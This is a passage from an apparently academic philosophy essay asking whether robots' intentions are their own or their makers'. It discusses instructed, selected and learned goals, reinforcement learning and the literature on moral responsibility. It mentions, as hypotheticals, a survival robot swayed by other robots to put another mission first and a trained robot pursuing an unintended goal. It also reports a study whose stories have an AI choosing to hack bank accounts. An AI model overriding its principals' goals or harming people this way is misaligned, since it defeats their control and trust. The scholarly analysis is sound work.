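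She could reply that the robot merely has a special place in memory for facts that affect its own wheels, and that this isn't self-consciousness. But for the sake of argument, she counted any internal state with propositional content as a thought, and she defined first-person thoughts in a similarly weak sense. By that standard, the robot comes close to having a first-person thought. If she also requires conscious awareness, she needs a different argument, because the cases of Johnson and Oedipus show only that there are two ways of representing oneself.

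### Berkich's replies

Berkich does not claim that robots are conscious, and he thinks it would be daft for a roboticist to say so at present. He attacks the second premise instead, replacing Castañeda's account of intention with one by Donald Davidson. On Davidson's account, someone does A with the intention of doing B if three conditions hold:

1. She has a pro-attitude, such as a desire, towards doing B.
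2. She believes that by doing A she will do B.
3. This attitude and belief cause her to do A in the right way.

The third condition excludes lucky accidents. Smith wants to go to London, England, so he boards a plane marked "London". The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's desire and belief led him to board, but he reaches England only by accident. Similarly, suppose planning the cup robot's route takes so much computation that a circuit overheats, the arm jerks, and the cup lands upright on the table. The robot's goal caused the delivery, but the robot did not deliver the cup intentionally.

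Davidson's conditions do not mention an "I". Baker could object that the second condition implicitly requires one, because the agent has to believe that she herself will do B. Berkich replies that this can be read in two ways. If the belief is "by doing A, I will do B", it requires self-consciousness. But the agent may only have to believe something about a thing that is in fact itself. Self-representation is enough for that, and a robot that marks its own position on its map represents itself.

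Berkich adds that Castañeda's account sets too high a standard even for people. If Thog the caveman had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the sabre-toothed tiger" before climbing, the tiger would probably eat him. This example is less convincing, because Castañeda required only a disposition to have such thoughts. Thog could have the disposition while climbing and the thought later, once he is safe.

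Davidson's account also creates difficulties for Berkich. As Berkich notes, Davidson denied that animals have beliefs, so he might well have denied that robots have them. In addition, the three conditions cover only the intention with which someone acts. Davidson at first denied that intentions were distinct mental states, and changed his mind in 1978, when he turned to intentions for the future. A robot could therefore meet the conditions while fetching the cup now but lack an intention to fetch it at six.

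Berkich then compares Baker's idea of programming to a wind-up toy car that came with notched plastic discs. Each disc made the car follow a particular route, so whoever cut the notches had settled in advance everything the car would do. But if the car had an echo-locator that cut new notches whenever the car met an obstacle, its route would depend on information that the maker never had. Berkich points out that real machines can gather information through sensors and learn by trial and error. Programs can also write further programs, or mutate and compete until a successful version emerges. In some of these cases, he says, there is in a real sense no programmer.

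Berkich's main example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told a rover where to go, and the rover mapped the terrain, compared possible routes for obstacles and slopes, then chose one and set off. Berkich thinks this comes closer to Davidson's account, although he calls it intention-formation "of the crudest sort". He also admits that someone still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and pro-attitudes.

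The rovers show that a machine can have a plan that no person had. A rover may pass to the left of a rock, for example, without anyone having intended it to. The same is true of Zhang and colleagues' household robot, which writes its own subgoals. But the claim about borrowed agency was about the machine's purpose, and Berkich's reply mostly addresses its information. Someone who regards the rover as an extension of mission control can accept that it found the route and still point out that mission control chose the destination.

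At that point the argument needs another premise, that an agent can't have an intention of its own if its purpose came from someone else. But an employee who carries a parcel because her manager told her to still has an intention of her own. Davidson's conditions don't support the premise either, since they require the agent to have a pro-attitude but don't restrict where it came from. So whether the rover has an intention of its own depends on whether it has any pro-attitude towards reaching its destination, and its skill at finding a route doesn't settle that.

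### What Baker later allowed

Baker's later work allowed for simpler agents. Berkich reports that Baker came to distinguish a robust first-person perspective, which requires a concept of oneself, from a rudimentary one, which does not. A dog that buries a bone and later digs it up reasons from her own position. She wants the bone and the bone is over there, so she digs there. She doesn't need a concept of herself to do this. Baker called such creatures minimal agents and included human infants among them.

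Her 1981 paper already had some tension on this point. In it, she grants that dogs do things intentionally in a limited sense, although they can't form the thoughts that full agency requires. If so, the fact that machines lack those thoughts shows only that they aren't agents in the way people are. They might still do some things intentionally.

The cup robot is also at the centre of its world, because its camera locates the cup relative to its base, two metres ahead and to the left. Whether this makes it a minimal agent depends on whether anything in the robot corresponds to the dog's wanting the bone. Berkich notes that a sceptic could refuse to extend the concession to robots by arguing that no one could program even a rudimentary perspective. He also complains that Baker never explained how a creature gets from the rudimentary perspective to the robust one, although children normally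 do so as they grow up.

Baker also came to think that being made for a purpose was not a defect. She argued that artefacts are no less real than natural objects, and that technology is blurring the line between them. Her examples included rats steered through implanted electrodes and bacteria used as batteries. Her early argument against robot agency did not depend on design either. If lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to assemble a working cup robot, the robot would have no maker, but Baker would have had the same reason to deny that it was an agent.

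If Baker's argument succeeds, robots have no intentions, but it doesn't follow that the intentions we attribute to a robot belong to its makers. Someone can intend to build a useful robot without ever intending that it move a particular cup to a particular table.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett agreed that a robot's intentionality is derived but argued that human intentionality is derived too. His view starts from a way of predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance. An observer takes this stance towards something when she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. The stance works well for a chess computer, whose next move is easier to predict from the aim of winning than from the state of its circuits. Dennett thought that, in both machines and people, there is no fact about what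 a state means beyond what the best interpretation of this kind supports.

John McCarthy took a related view in a draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976). He thought ascribing beliefs or intentions to a machine was legitimate when it expressed the same information about the machine as it would about a person. By this standard, "the robot intends to recharge" is acceptable if it gives us the sort of information about the robot that "Anna intends to eat" gives us about Anna.

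Dennett illustrates derived meaning with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When someone inserts an object of the right size and weight, the machine goes into a state that means "this is a quarter". If the object is a worthless metal disc, the state is a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which vending machines could not distinguish from American quarters. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and it is a mistake when an American quarter triggers it. The meaning depends entirely on what people use the machine for.

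Searle and others who believe in original intentionality accept all this for the drinks machine but deny that it applies to people. They think people's thoughts have a definite meaning independent of any use or interpretation. Dennett uses his survival robot to challenge that position.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after the capsule, and someone might build a motorway through a fixed installation. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for energy.

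You will be unconscious, so the robot will have to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, and your robot may have to compete with their robots for fuel and water, or form alliances with them. It will have to monitor its own internal states and learn from its errors. It may set itself projects that last a century, and some may be bad for you if another robot persuades yours to put a different mission first.

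Anyone who thinks an artefact can have only derived intentionality has to say that this robot merely seems to plan and decide, because its whole purpose came from you. Dennett then cites Richard Dawkins's view that people and other organisms are survival machines for their genes. Our bodies and brains evolved because they helped to preserve genes, just as you built the robot to preserve you. We can ignore that purpose and pursue others, and so can the robot. If the robot's purposes are derived because of how it came about, then ours are too.

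In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says he was astonished that many philosophers dismissed or ignored this comparison, since he regarded the biology behind it as uncontroversial.

One obvious reply is that the robot, unlike us, had a designer who thought about what it was for, whereas natural selection has no thoughts, plans or foresight. Dennett accepts this. He says selection can favour a heart because it pumps blood, even though nothing represents that reason. He also recognises that it sounds odd for real human intentions to depend on the merely metaphorical intentions of genes.

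The difference between a robot's makers and our genes matters most for deciding who owns an intention. A robot's intentions could belong to its makers instead of the robot, but ours could belong to no one except us, because genes can't intend anything. A defender of the argument from design can therefore say that a purpose is borrowed only if it came from someone who could intend it.

Yet an intention doesn't seem to stop being an agent's own just because a designer foresaw it. If parents choose their daughter's genes so that she will love music, and at thirty she sits down at the piano because she wants to play, the intention to play is hers even though her parents planned for it. One could object that she is conscious and can give up music, while the robot isn't conscious and can't give up its goal. That may be right, but it would mean that the robot's intentions aren't its own because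 it lacks consciousness or the ability to reject a goal, not because somebody designed it.

Searle's own position also survives Dennett's comparison. He thought that brains have intrinsic intentionality because of their biology, however they came to exist, and that running a program does not supply it. So he can say that the survival robot lacks intrinsic intentionality because it has the wrong internal makeup, without relying on the fact that someone built it. Dennett's thought experiment counts against the claim that being designed is enough to make a purpose derived, a narrower claim than Searle's.

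### Whether selection designs as engineers do

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, raises a more technical objection. Something external can help explain a feature without making the feature derived. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but its colour isn't derived from his care with the coffee. Nanay argues that calling a computer's intentionality derived means saying that the programmer's design is sufficient to explain what the computer is supposed to do. Dennett therefore has to show that natural selection is sufficient to explain what human minds are supposed to do.

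Philosophers disagree about whether selection can explain an organism's traits at all. Suppose a mutation gives a female animal sharp teeth, while her brother has blunt teeth and starves. Her pup inherits the sharp teeth. Elliott Sober would say that mutation and inheritance explain the pup's teeth and that selection doesn't, since the pup would have had the same teeth if its uncle had lived. Karen Neander replies that selection can help explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations. Nanay doesn't rely on either answer here, but he points out that Dennett needs Neander to be right.

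Nanay sees a further problem with Dennett's account of function. On that account, a corkscrew has the function of opening bottles because someone designed it for that, and a heart has the function of pumping blood because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping blood. The explanation of the heart works only if today's heart is the same kind of thing as the earlier ones, and Nanay argues that Dennett has no way to say what makes it so. Shape can't be the criterion, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Common ancestry can't be either, because an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian share an ancestry, but a wing is not a foreleg. The usual answer is that hearts share a function, but Dennett can't rely on that because function is what he is trying to explain.

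Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours is not. But his argument may prove too much. If it works, it threatens any attempt to explain the function of hearts by natural selection, and many biologists and philosophers would rather look for a better account of what a heart is than give up such explanations. Nanay says he has shown only that Dennett's way of defending the similarity between computers' intentionality and ours fails. He does not claim to have shown that computers can't think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

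### Instructed, selected and learned goals

Nanay's standard is useful for analysing robots because it concerns how much of a goal the designers' work explains, which differs between instructed, selected and learned goals.

The argument fits the selecting robot best. Its makers wrote a list of goals and a rule for selecting among them, with deliveries of this kind in mind. Given the scene in the kitchen, that list and rule are enough to explain why the robot has the goal of bringing the cup.

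An instructed robot's particular goal is just as easy to trace to a person, but that person is usually not the maker. The householder wanted the red cup on the table and said so. If the robot's intention belongs to anyone other than the robot, it belongs to her, because the engineers knew nothing about her cup and only built a machine that would adopt the goals people gave it.

Learned goals are harder to trace to a robot's makers. Suppose training worked, and the robot now brings the red cup as everyone had hoped. The engineers and the people who compared recordings may never have thought about delivering a cup in this house. Their intentions still explain a good deal of the robot's behavior, because the engineers chose the training method and would have kept training if the robot had ignored the cups.

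When training goes wrong, much less of the robot's goal can be traced to its makers. The engineers' design is not enough to explain why the robot pursues the left-hand cup, since that also depended on accidents of training. By Nanay's standard, that goal is not derived from the engineers. The robot's function is still derived from them, since it is supposed to bring the red cup and its owner could reasonably return it as faulty. A learned goal can therefore differ from the purpose the makers gave the robot, and the claim that the robot's intentions belong to them is weakest when it does.

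The argument from design is therefore stronger against instructed and selected goals than against learned ones. Searle's and Baker's arguments apply equally to all three. If running a program can't produce meaning, as Searle argues, it doesn't matter whether an engineer wrote the program or training produced it. If a machine can't think "I shall", as Baker argues, it can't think so about any goal.

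A goal that can't be traced to the makers isn't necessarily the robot's own. When a clock gains five minutes a day, nobody intended that, and neither does the clock. The left-hand cup might likewise be something that nobody intended, including the robot. Fred Dretske largely sided with Searle about the computers of his day, but he thought that a machine's own history of learning could make a goal its own.

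## Whether learning, endorsing or revising a goal makes it the robot's own

Dretske distinguished what triggers a movement from why that trigger causes that movement. When the selecting robot's battery runs low, a voltage reading sends the robot to its charger. The reading explains why the robot goes now, but not why low readings send it to the charger instead of, say, making it ring a bell. To explain that, we have to mention the engineer who connected low readings to going to the charger. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that a state explains behaviour as the agent's own thought only if the agent's own learning gave the state its control over that behaviour.

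### What the robot has learned

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for an action. The system must have an internal state that correlates with some feature of the environment, and it must learn, partly because of that correlation, to produce a certain output when it is in that state. For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, they taste good, and it learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske would say that the state now represents red pellets and that this content helps to cause the pecking. A thermostat has a state that correlates with cold rooms and turns on the heating, but it does not meet the conditions because it did not learn the connection.

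By this standard, the selecting robot's trips to the charger are not actions, because an engineer wrote the rule behind them. The trained robot's deliveries are actions if part of its network responds to cups and training gave that response control of the arm because it correlated with the presence of cups. The instructed robot's movements are not actions if a programmer wrote the links between words, objects and movements, but they are if the robot learned from recordings which movements go with "red cup". Even then, what it learned was how to respond to requests, and tonight's goal still came from the householder.

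Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Butlin suggests, as one answer, that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial comes from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial networks. Dretske may have been objecting only to abilities that engineers install ready-made, which would reconcile the two positions.

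### What an action leads to

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it produced an answer, received the correct label and adjusted its weights. Some pattern of activity inside it came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, training strengthened the link between the pattern and the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it isn't pursuing anything. Like a heart, it has a function that it can perform well or badly, but Butlin argues that neither is an agent.

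AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input and the system's outputs don't affect what it sees next. A reinforcement learner receives a reward and a new situation that depends partly on what it just did. To do well, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can earn more. In Q-learning, a common method, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and corrects it in the direction of

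δ = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the cup robot earns 10 for carrying the cup from the kitchen to the table, which ends the task, and nothing for entering the kitchen. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the robot applies each correction in full. On the first trip, the estimate for entering the kitchen stays at 0 and the estimate for carrying the cup rises to 10. On the second trip, the correction for entering the kitchen is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If straightening the hall rug would earn 2 and end the task, the robot will now prefer entering the kitchen to straightening the rug, although entering the kitchen itself has never earned a reward.

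Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. He defines an agent as something that produces outputs selectively because of a process that includes learning and has this sensitivity. The agent need not represent where its actions lead. In Monte Carlo control, for example, the program averages the total reward that followed each action in each state, and comes to favour the actions with higher averages.

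The trained robot is an agent by Butlin's standard if it learned through reinforcement. It is still an agent after its engineers freeze its network, because that learning still explains what it does. Butlin says that programs that only plan with a model their programmer supplied are not agents, since they have learned nothing. That excludes an instructed robot with a conventional planner, such as Gomez and colleagues' book-carrying robot. Yet that robot came closer than the learned policies to doing what Bratman expects of an intention.

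The selecting robot also fails if its designers wrote the rule for choosing. It could fail even if it learned from the household's reactions which goal on its list pleases people most, because Butlin excludes programs that learn which option brings the most reward when their choice doesn't affect the situation they face next. The robot could qualify if it also learned that fetching the cup leaves too little battery charge for wiping the table.

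Butlin describes minimal agency, which is less than having intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency notes that beings that can't act intentionally can apparently still be genuine agents. The trained robot can therefore pass Butlin's test without having an intention in Bratman's sense.

### Robots that learn by imitation

Vision-language-action models typically learn to match the movements in recorded demonstrations, much as AlexNet learned to match labels.

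Butlin considers a supervised system that copies a reinforcement learner's behaviour perfectly. The copied actions have instrumental value, but that value influenced the copy only through the training data, so he concludes that the copy is not an agent. By the same reasoning, a robot that learned to deliver cups purely by imitation has no goal. It steers into the kitchen because it learned to copy a demonstrator who went there for the cup. Rolf and Asada also thought supervised learning was unsuitable for robots that must develop goals by themselves, because it relies on a teacher.

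*Position Paper* (2024), which concerns AI systems that act in physical and virtual environments, sets a less demanding standard for agency than Butlin does. It attributes agency to a model that predicts the best action from instructions, sensor readings and past actions, because the model's actions are directed at goals. For Butlin, whether the model has agency would also depend on how it learned to predict those actions.

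His answer has the awkward consequence that a frozen reinforcement learner could have a goal while its perfect copy had none, even though the two would behave identically in every situation. Philosophers have long debated a similar case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact replica of a living person. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the intuition that the replica would have thoughts like anyone else's, which counts against theories like Dretske's. Butlin accepts that the replica would not immediately be an agent.

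Duplicating a person is only a thought experiment, but a manufacturer can train one network and copy it into a thousand robots, none of which has practised anything. Butlin says that his claims concern particular running systems rather than algorithms, so it is unclear whether each copy has the right history. Unlike the swamp creature, a copy owes its abilities to learning. A defender could add that copying preserves the structure that instrumental learning shaped, while imitation rebuilds the behaviour by a process that ignores consequences. That distinction seems fair, but it makes the history less clearly the robot's own, since a thousand robots would share it.

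Engineers can also combine the two kinds of training, for example by having a robot learn its grip by imitation and its route by reinforcement. Butlin holds that a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does. On his account, this robot would have a goal in taking its route but not in closing its fingers to a particular width.

### Acting for a reason

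Model-based reinforcement learners also look ahead before they act. Butlin's example, the R-Max algorithm, calculates the results of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and begins the best one. Suppose a robot of this kind has learned that the back door also leads to the kitchen. If it detects that the usual way is blocked, it can switch to the back door even if it has never fetched a cup by that route.

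Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that learners that search forward in this way can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The robot uses the back door because it leads to the cup, and this fact appears in the calculation that selects the route. If someone asks "Why?" in Anscombe's sense, the answer could now come from something in the robot.

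Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, sets a higher standard. He distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. In his example, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows her purpose but doesn't at first know why a kiss would serve it. Once she works that out, she carries on, now aware of her reason.

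The robot that looks ahead has a model that connects the action with the purpose, a connection Ayesha initially lacked. But it doesn't treat the connection as a reason, or care whether the reason is good. On Butterfill's account, dogs, rats and infants don't either, yet they act purposively and intelligently. Most people would say a dog digging for its bone is pursuing an aim of its own, so this shortcoming doesn't prove the robot's aim belongs to someone else.

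*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent as something that can model the counterfactual outcomes of its actions, so agency of any kind requires looking ahead. This definition would exclude the robot that learned by simple Q-learning, which Butlin counts as an agent. Because the book-carrying robot predicts what its actions will do, the definition would probably include it, although Butlin does not. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether looking ahead can make up for a lack of learning.

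### Wanting to want the cup on the table

Someone can learn a desire and still disown it, as many smokers do. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* explains this by distinguishing desires to do things from desires about one's own desires. It focuses especially on cases where someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own will moved him. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it, so he has made it his own.

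Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but no preferences about which of them should move it, and he included animals and very young children. If the cup robots have desires at all, they are wantons too. The instructed robot has no attitude towards being a robot that takes on requests. The selecting robot ranks "recharge" above "bring cup", but this is a choice between goals, not a preference about what should move it. The trained robot may be strongly disposed to bring the cup, but a strong disposition isn't approval, any more than the unwilling addict's craving is.

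Designers could add a program that compares each active goal with a stored description of how the robot should behave and blocks any goal that doesn't fit. This has roughly the structure Frankfurt describes, but if the designers wrote the description, the approval also comes from them. Gary Watson raised a general form of this problem in 1975. A desire about desires is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should count as more the agent's own than any other desire. If a further desire has to endorse it, that one needs endorsing too, and the series never ends. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively, whereas the robot's series ends because its designers stopped adding programs.

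An intention may not require endorsement. The unwilling addict may cross town, borrow money and cancel an appointment to get the drug. He works out means and rules out conflicting plans, so by Bratman's standards he intends to get it, and the intention is no one else's. A robot that can't endorse its goals can't make them its own in Frankfurt's sense, but it might still be the one that intends to bring the cup.

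### Implantation or upbringing

Alfred Mele doubted that endorsing a goal is enough to make it one's own, even in Frankfurt's sense. He imagined two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has come to value her work above everything else, while Beth has other priorities. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers to give Ann's values to Beth overnight. The next day, Beth examines her new priorities and fully endorses them. Mele concluded that Ann is autonomous in working so hard and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to govern her own values. Frankfurt disagreed. He thought that even someone whose whole character came from manipulators could be responsible for acting on it, provided she identified with it.

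Derk Pereboom used a series of similar cases to argue against moral responsibility in general. In each, Plum kills White for selfish reasons and endorses his desire to do so. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's mental states from moment to moment. In the second, they give him his selfish way of reasoning at the start of his life and then leave him alone. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any case and the next, so if Plum isn't responsible in the first, he isn't responsible in the last.

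Training a robot resembles both brainwashing and upbringing. Engineers decide what to reward, the algorithm changes the robot's weights without its agreement, and a software update can replace a goal overnight, which suggests that the goals are implanted, as in brainwashing. The process is more like upbringing in that a reinforcement learner acquires its goal gradually through trial and error, and may end up with one that nobody planned. Children also acquire their first values before they can assess them.

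Mele's objection to what happened to Beth depends on her already having values and the ability to judge new ones. A robot at the start of training has neither, so training doesn't bypass anything. Its situation is closer to an infant's than to Beth's. Retraining a robot that already has settled goals looks more like brainwashing, but none of the three cup robots could judge its goals, so the engineers had no such ability to bypass.

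The comparison with upbringing fails at the stage when a child can judge what her parents taught her. Parents usually hope she will reach that stage, and she may then reject some of what she learned. The engineers wanted a robot that reliably brings cups, so they had no reason to train it to question whether it should. The robot's starting point may be no worse than a child's, but nothing in its training leads it to adopt or reject its goals for itself, as a child eventually can with her parents' values.

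If Pereboom is right, even a good upbringing can't make people responsible in the relevant sense. But it is hard to deny that Plum intends to kill White in the versions where the manipulation or training ended long before the murder. Some critics doubt that he is still an agent when neuroscientists control him moment by moment, but engineers who finished training a cup robot months ago don't control it that way.

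### A reward function that learning cannot change

Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that no reinforcement learner can do, at the deepest level, what a child does when she rejects her parents' values. He presented the argument in May 2026 at *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* at UMass Amherst.

An agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes may reach the grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which path leads where. But if its estimates of future reward are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will go to the cheese. In Sripada's terms, it cannot knowingly and competently choose the grapes. Likewise, an agent whose reward function favours bad outcomes over good ones cannot knowingly and competently choose the good ones.

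Learning can't free the agent from its reward function either. Learning adjusts the agent's estimates and policy, and the reward function determines which adjustments count as improvements. The agent could learn to value the path to the grapes if it led to cheese, but no experience would teach it to prefer grapes for their own sake. Sripada concludes that such an agent is not morally responsible for the bad things it does. Unlike older arguments for similar conclusions, his doesn't assume that the distant past determines everything, or that people must be responsible for their preferences before they can be responsible for acting on them.

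An agent can come to value objects that its reward function does not mention. In Sripada's example, a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team, starts with an innate liking for displays of athleticism and for the company of his father and friends. Through these he becomes attached to the team, which then becomes a source of reward. A robot could similarly become attached to a particular red cup and still be subject to the argument, because the basis of the attachment would have been there from the start.

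Sripada considers several ways to give the agent more freedom. A larger world offers more choices, but the same reward function ranks them all. Randomness doesn't help, because an agent that takes the recommended action only 90% of the time is just less predictable. A higher-order reward function could let the agent choose between first-order ones, but it would be fixed in advance and would determine which first-order functions the agent could knowingly and competently choose.

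A designer could also reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and let it work out the details. The agent might begin by deceiving others for its own benefit, ask whether it could will that everyone did so, find that it could not, and stop. Another designer could reward an agent for doing whatever its selfish interests require. That agent could reach the same moral principle by the same reasoning, but the principle would not affect what it did.

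Another objection is that experience might correct an agent's aims in the way that evidence corrects beliefs in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent begins with credences (degrees of belief) and updates them on evidence. As long as it doesn't start out certain of anything, enough evidence will bring its credences close to the truth wherever they began. Sripada replies that this analogy compares the wrong parts.

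| | Bayesian learner | Reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|
| Learning changes | Credences | Value estimates and policy |
| Learning leaves fixed | The measure of accuracy | The reward function |

The Brier score measures accuracy by penalising the squared difference between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If a robot is 90% confident that the kitchen door is locked and finds it open, its penalty is 0.9², or 0.81. Evidence can lower its confidence to 20%, which reduces the penalty to 0.04. But no evidence about doors could make the robot prefer larger penalties, just as nothing it learns about cups could make it prefer less reward.

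### Feedback that changes the reward

The objection is stronger if rewards are a kind of evidence. At the same symposium, de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argued that standard reinforcement learning conflates two roles of reward, as something the agent learns from and as something it tries to maximise. He thinks that people and other natural agents learn from the reward signal but do not try to maximise it. On his view, the signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, much as a signal from the retina is evidence about how far away something is. Other evidence can then correct the signal's effects. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before taking a bite.

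This suits a robot that updates its reward function from human feedback. Suppose the cup robot gives equal odds to the householder wanting the red cup and wanting whichever cup is on the left. It brings the left-hand cup, which happens to be blue, and she says "no, the other one". If she would say this 90% of the time when she wanted the red cup, and 10% of the time when she wanted the left-hand one, the probability that she wants the red cup becomes

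0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The robot now assigns a higher value to bringing the red cup and a lower value to bringing the left-hand cup. Through its own learning, it has changed what it pursues, which Sripada's argument seemed to rule out.

Sripada could reply as he did about higher-order rewards. The robot has changed its estimate of what the householder wants, but it still aims to give her what she wants, and none of her answers will change that aim. On de Font-Reaulx's account, too, the ultimate target never changes. His proposal shows that an agent can knowingly act against a reward signal it has reason to distrust, as someone might refuse a drug that would feel wonderful. So Sripada's argument must be about the target, not the signal. The agent's estimate of the target can also be permanently wrong if the signal is systematically misleading, for instance if it rewards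 sugar when the real target is healthy eating.

Engineers can also keep updating a robot more directly, by asking people for new comparisons each month, refitting the reward function and retraining the policy. The reward function then changes over the robot's life as people give new answers, but the fitting procedure always uses the same standard, which is to make those answers as probable as possible. The robot's own reinforcement learning doesn't change the reward function, and the robot contributes only the behaviour that people judge. Similarly, a robot that sets itself goals out of curiosity can invent new goals but can't alter the measure of how interesting they are.

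### Goals that differ from the reward

Sripada treats the reward function as capturing what the agent aims at. That is doubtful for the robot that was rewarded for bringing the red cup but learned to bring the left-hand one. If a robot's goal is the one that best fits its behaviour, as Shah and colleagues propose, this robot's goal is to bring the left-hand cup. Whenever the cups have swapped places, it pursues that goal competently but brings a cup that its reward function does not reward.

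Sripada could answer that the robot overestimates the reward for bringing the blue cup, so it isn't acting knowingly. Butlin's account supports this answer because it takes an agent's standard of success from its history of learning. Learning favoured actions that led to more reward, so on his account the robot has failed by its own standard. But it is odd to say this of a robot that no longer contains a reward function and would bring the left-hand cup however well its cameras worked. Butlin notes that his account of goals isn't meant to describe what someone has in mind when acting.

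The argument can be restated without rewards as the claim that a robot can't knowingly and competently act against its ultimate goal, whatever that goal is. This is close to true by definition and seems equally true of people, because someone who deliberately gives up one aim usually does so for the sake of another. The restated argument therefore depends on whether the agent can revise its ultimate goal. The left-hand robot can't while its network is frozen. If training resumed with the red cup in varied places, the reward might well correct it, but again the engineers would have arranged the change.

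People revise their goals too, but not all at once. A host may realise that she has always cared too much about a tidy table, but she judges each goal by others that she isn't questioning at the time. Sripada would say that something fixed must still determine which goal takes priority. He calls it an open empirical question whether people are reinforcement learners. If they are, and if he is right that something must stay fixed, nobody can revise everything, so this inability doesn't distinguish robots from people. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* gives some reason to doubt that people are such learners, because they can keep to an intention when their current values favour putting it off.

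It seems more reasonable to ask how much of its own motivation an agent can revise. The instructed robot can change its plan but not its habit of taking on whatever people request. The selecting robot can change goals as often as its rule allows but can't change the rule. A trained robot with a frozen policy can't revise even a mistaken preference for the left. One that treats people's reactions as evidence can correct that preference, but not its aim of satisfying people. The host can revise more of her motivation than any of these robots, since she can ask whether her guests' wishes deserve so much of her attention.

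Even if Sripada is right, his argument rules out only moral responsibility, which requires more than an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging someone responsible involves attributing certain powers to her and seeing her behaviour as arising in the right way from her use of them. Sripada's agent lacks the power to escape a bad reward function by choice or learning. But he allows that complex reinforcement learners can deliberate, plan and make choices. The agent in his argument also knows what its actions will bring about and selects them for that reason. Such an agent could intend harm without deserving blame for it, and the intention would not be its designer's just because the agent could not want anything else.

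## Consequences for blame and moral status

Even if Sripada is right that reinforcement learners can't deserve blame, people often blame machines that cause harm. How much they blame the machine or the people around it depends partly on who they think decided what the machine would do.

### How people assign blame

Psychologists do not seem to have run the most direct experiment, which would describe the same robot and accident each time and vary only whether someone had ordered the action, the robot had selected it from options its designers had listed, or the robot had learned it. Participants would then judge what the robot intended and how much the robot, its user and its maker were to blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026) came closest in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, but they studied a software agent without a body and did not ask what people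 thought it intended.

British and American participants each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts, then rated blame from 0 to 100. Just over 50 people read each story.

| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal (making money) and the means (hacking) | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the means | 74 | 50 |
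| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

The difference in blame between the user and the AI was large in the first story (0.96 standard deviations). In the other two it was moderate (0.48 and 0.44) and in the opposite direction. People blamed the AI more when it chose the hacking, but no more than that when it also chose the goal. If people judge robots in the same way, they may care less about who set the goal than about who chose the harmful means.

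Following orders excused the AI more than it excused a person. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that a person hacked the accounts because an AI had told them to, the person scored 87 for blame. The researchers suggest that participants thought a person was freer to refuse.

The user also received less blame when the researchers added a developer who had skipped safety tests to the story, while the AI's blame hardly changed. When they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, blame for a user who had only asked for money was 28 instead of 50. Household robots often consist of several programs, so the way a lawyer describes the robot might affect how harshly a jury judges the person who instructed it.

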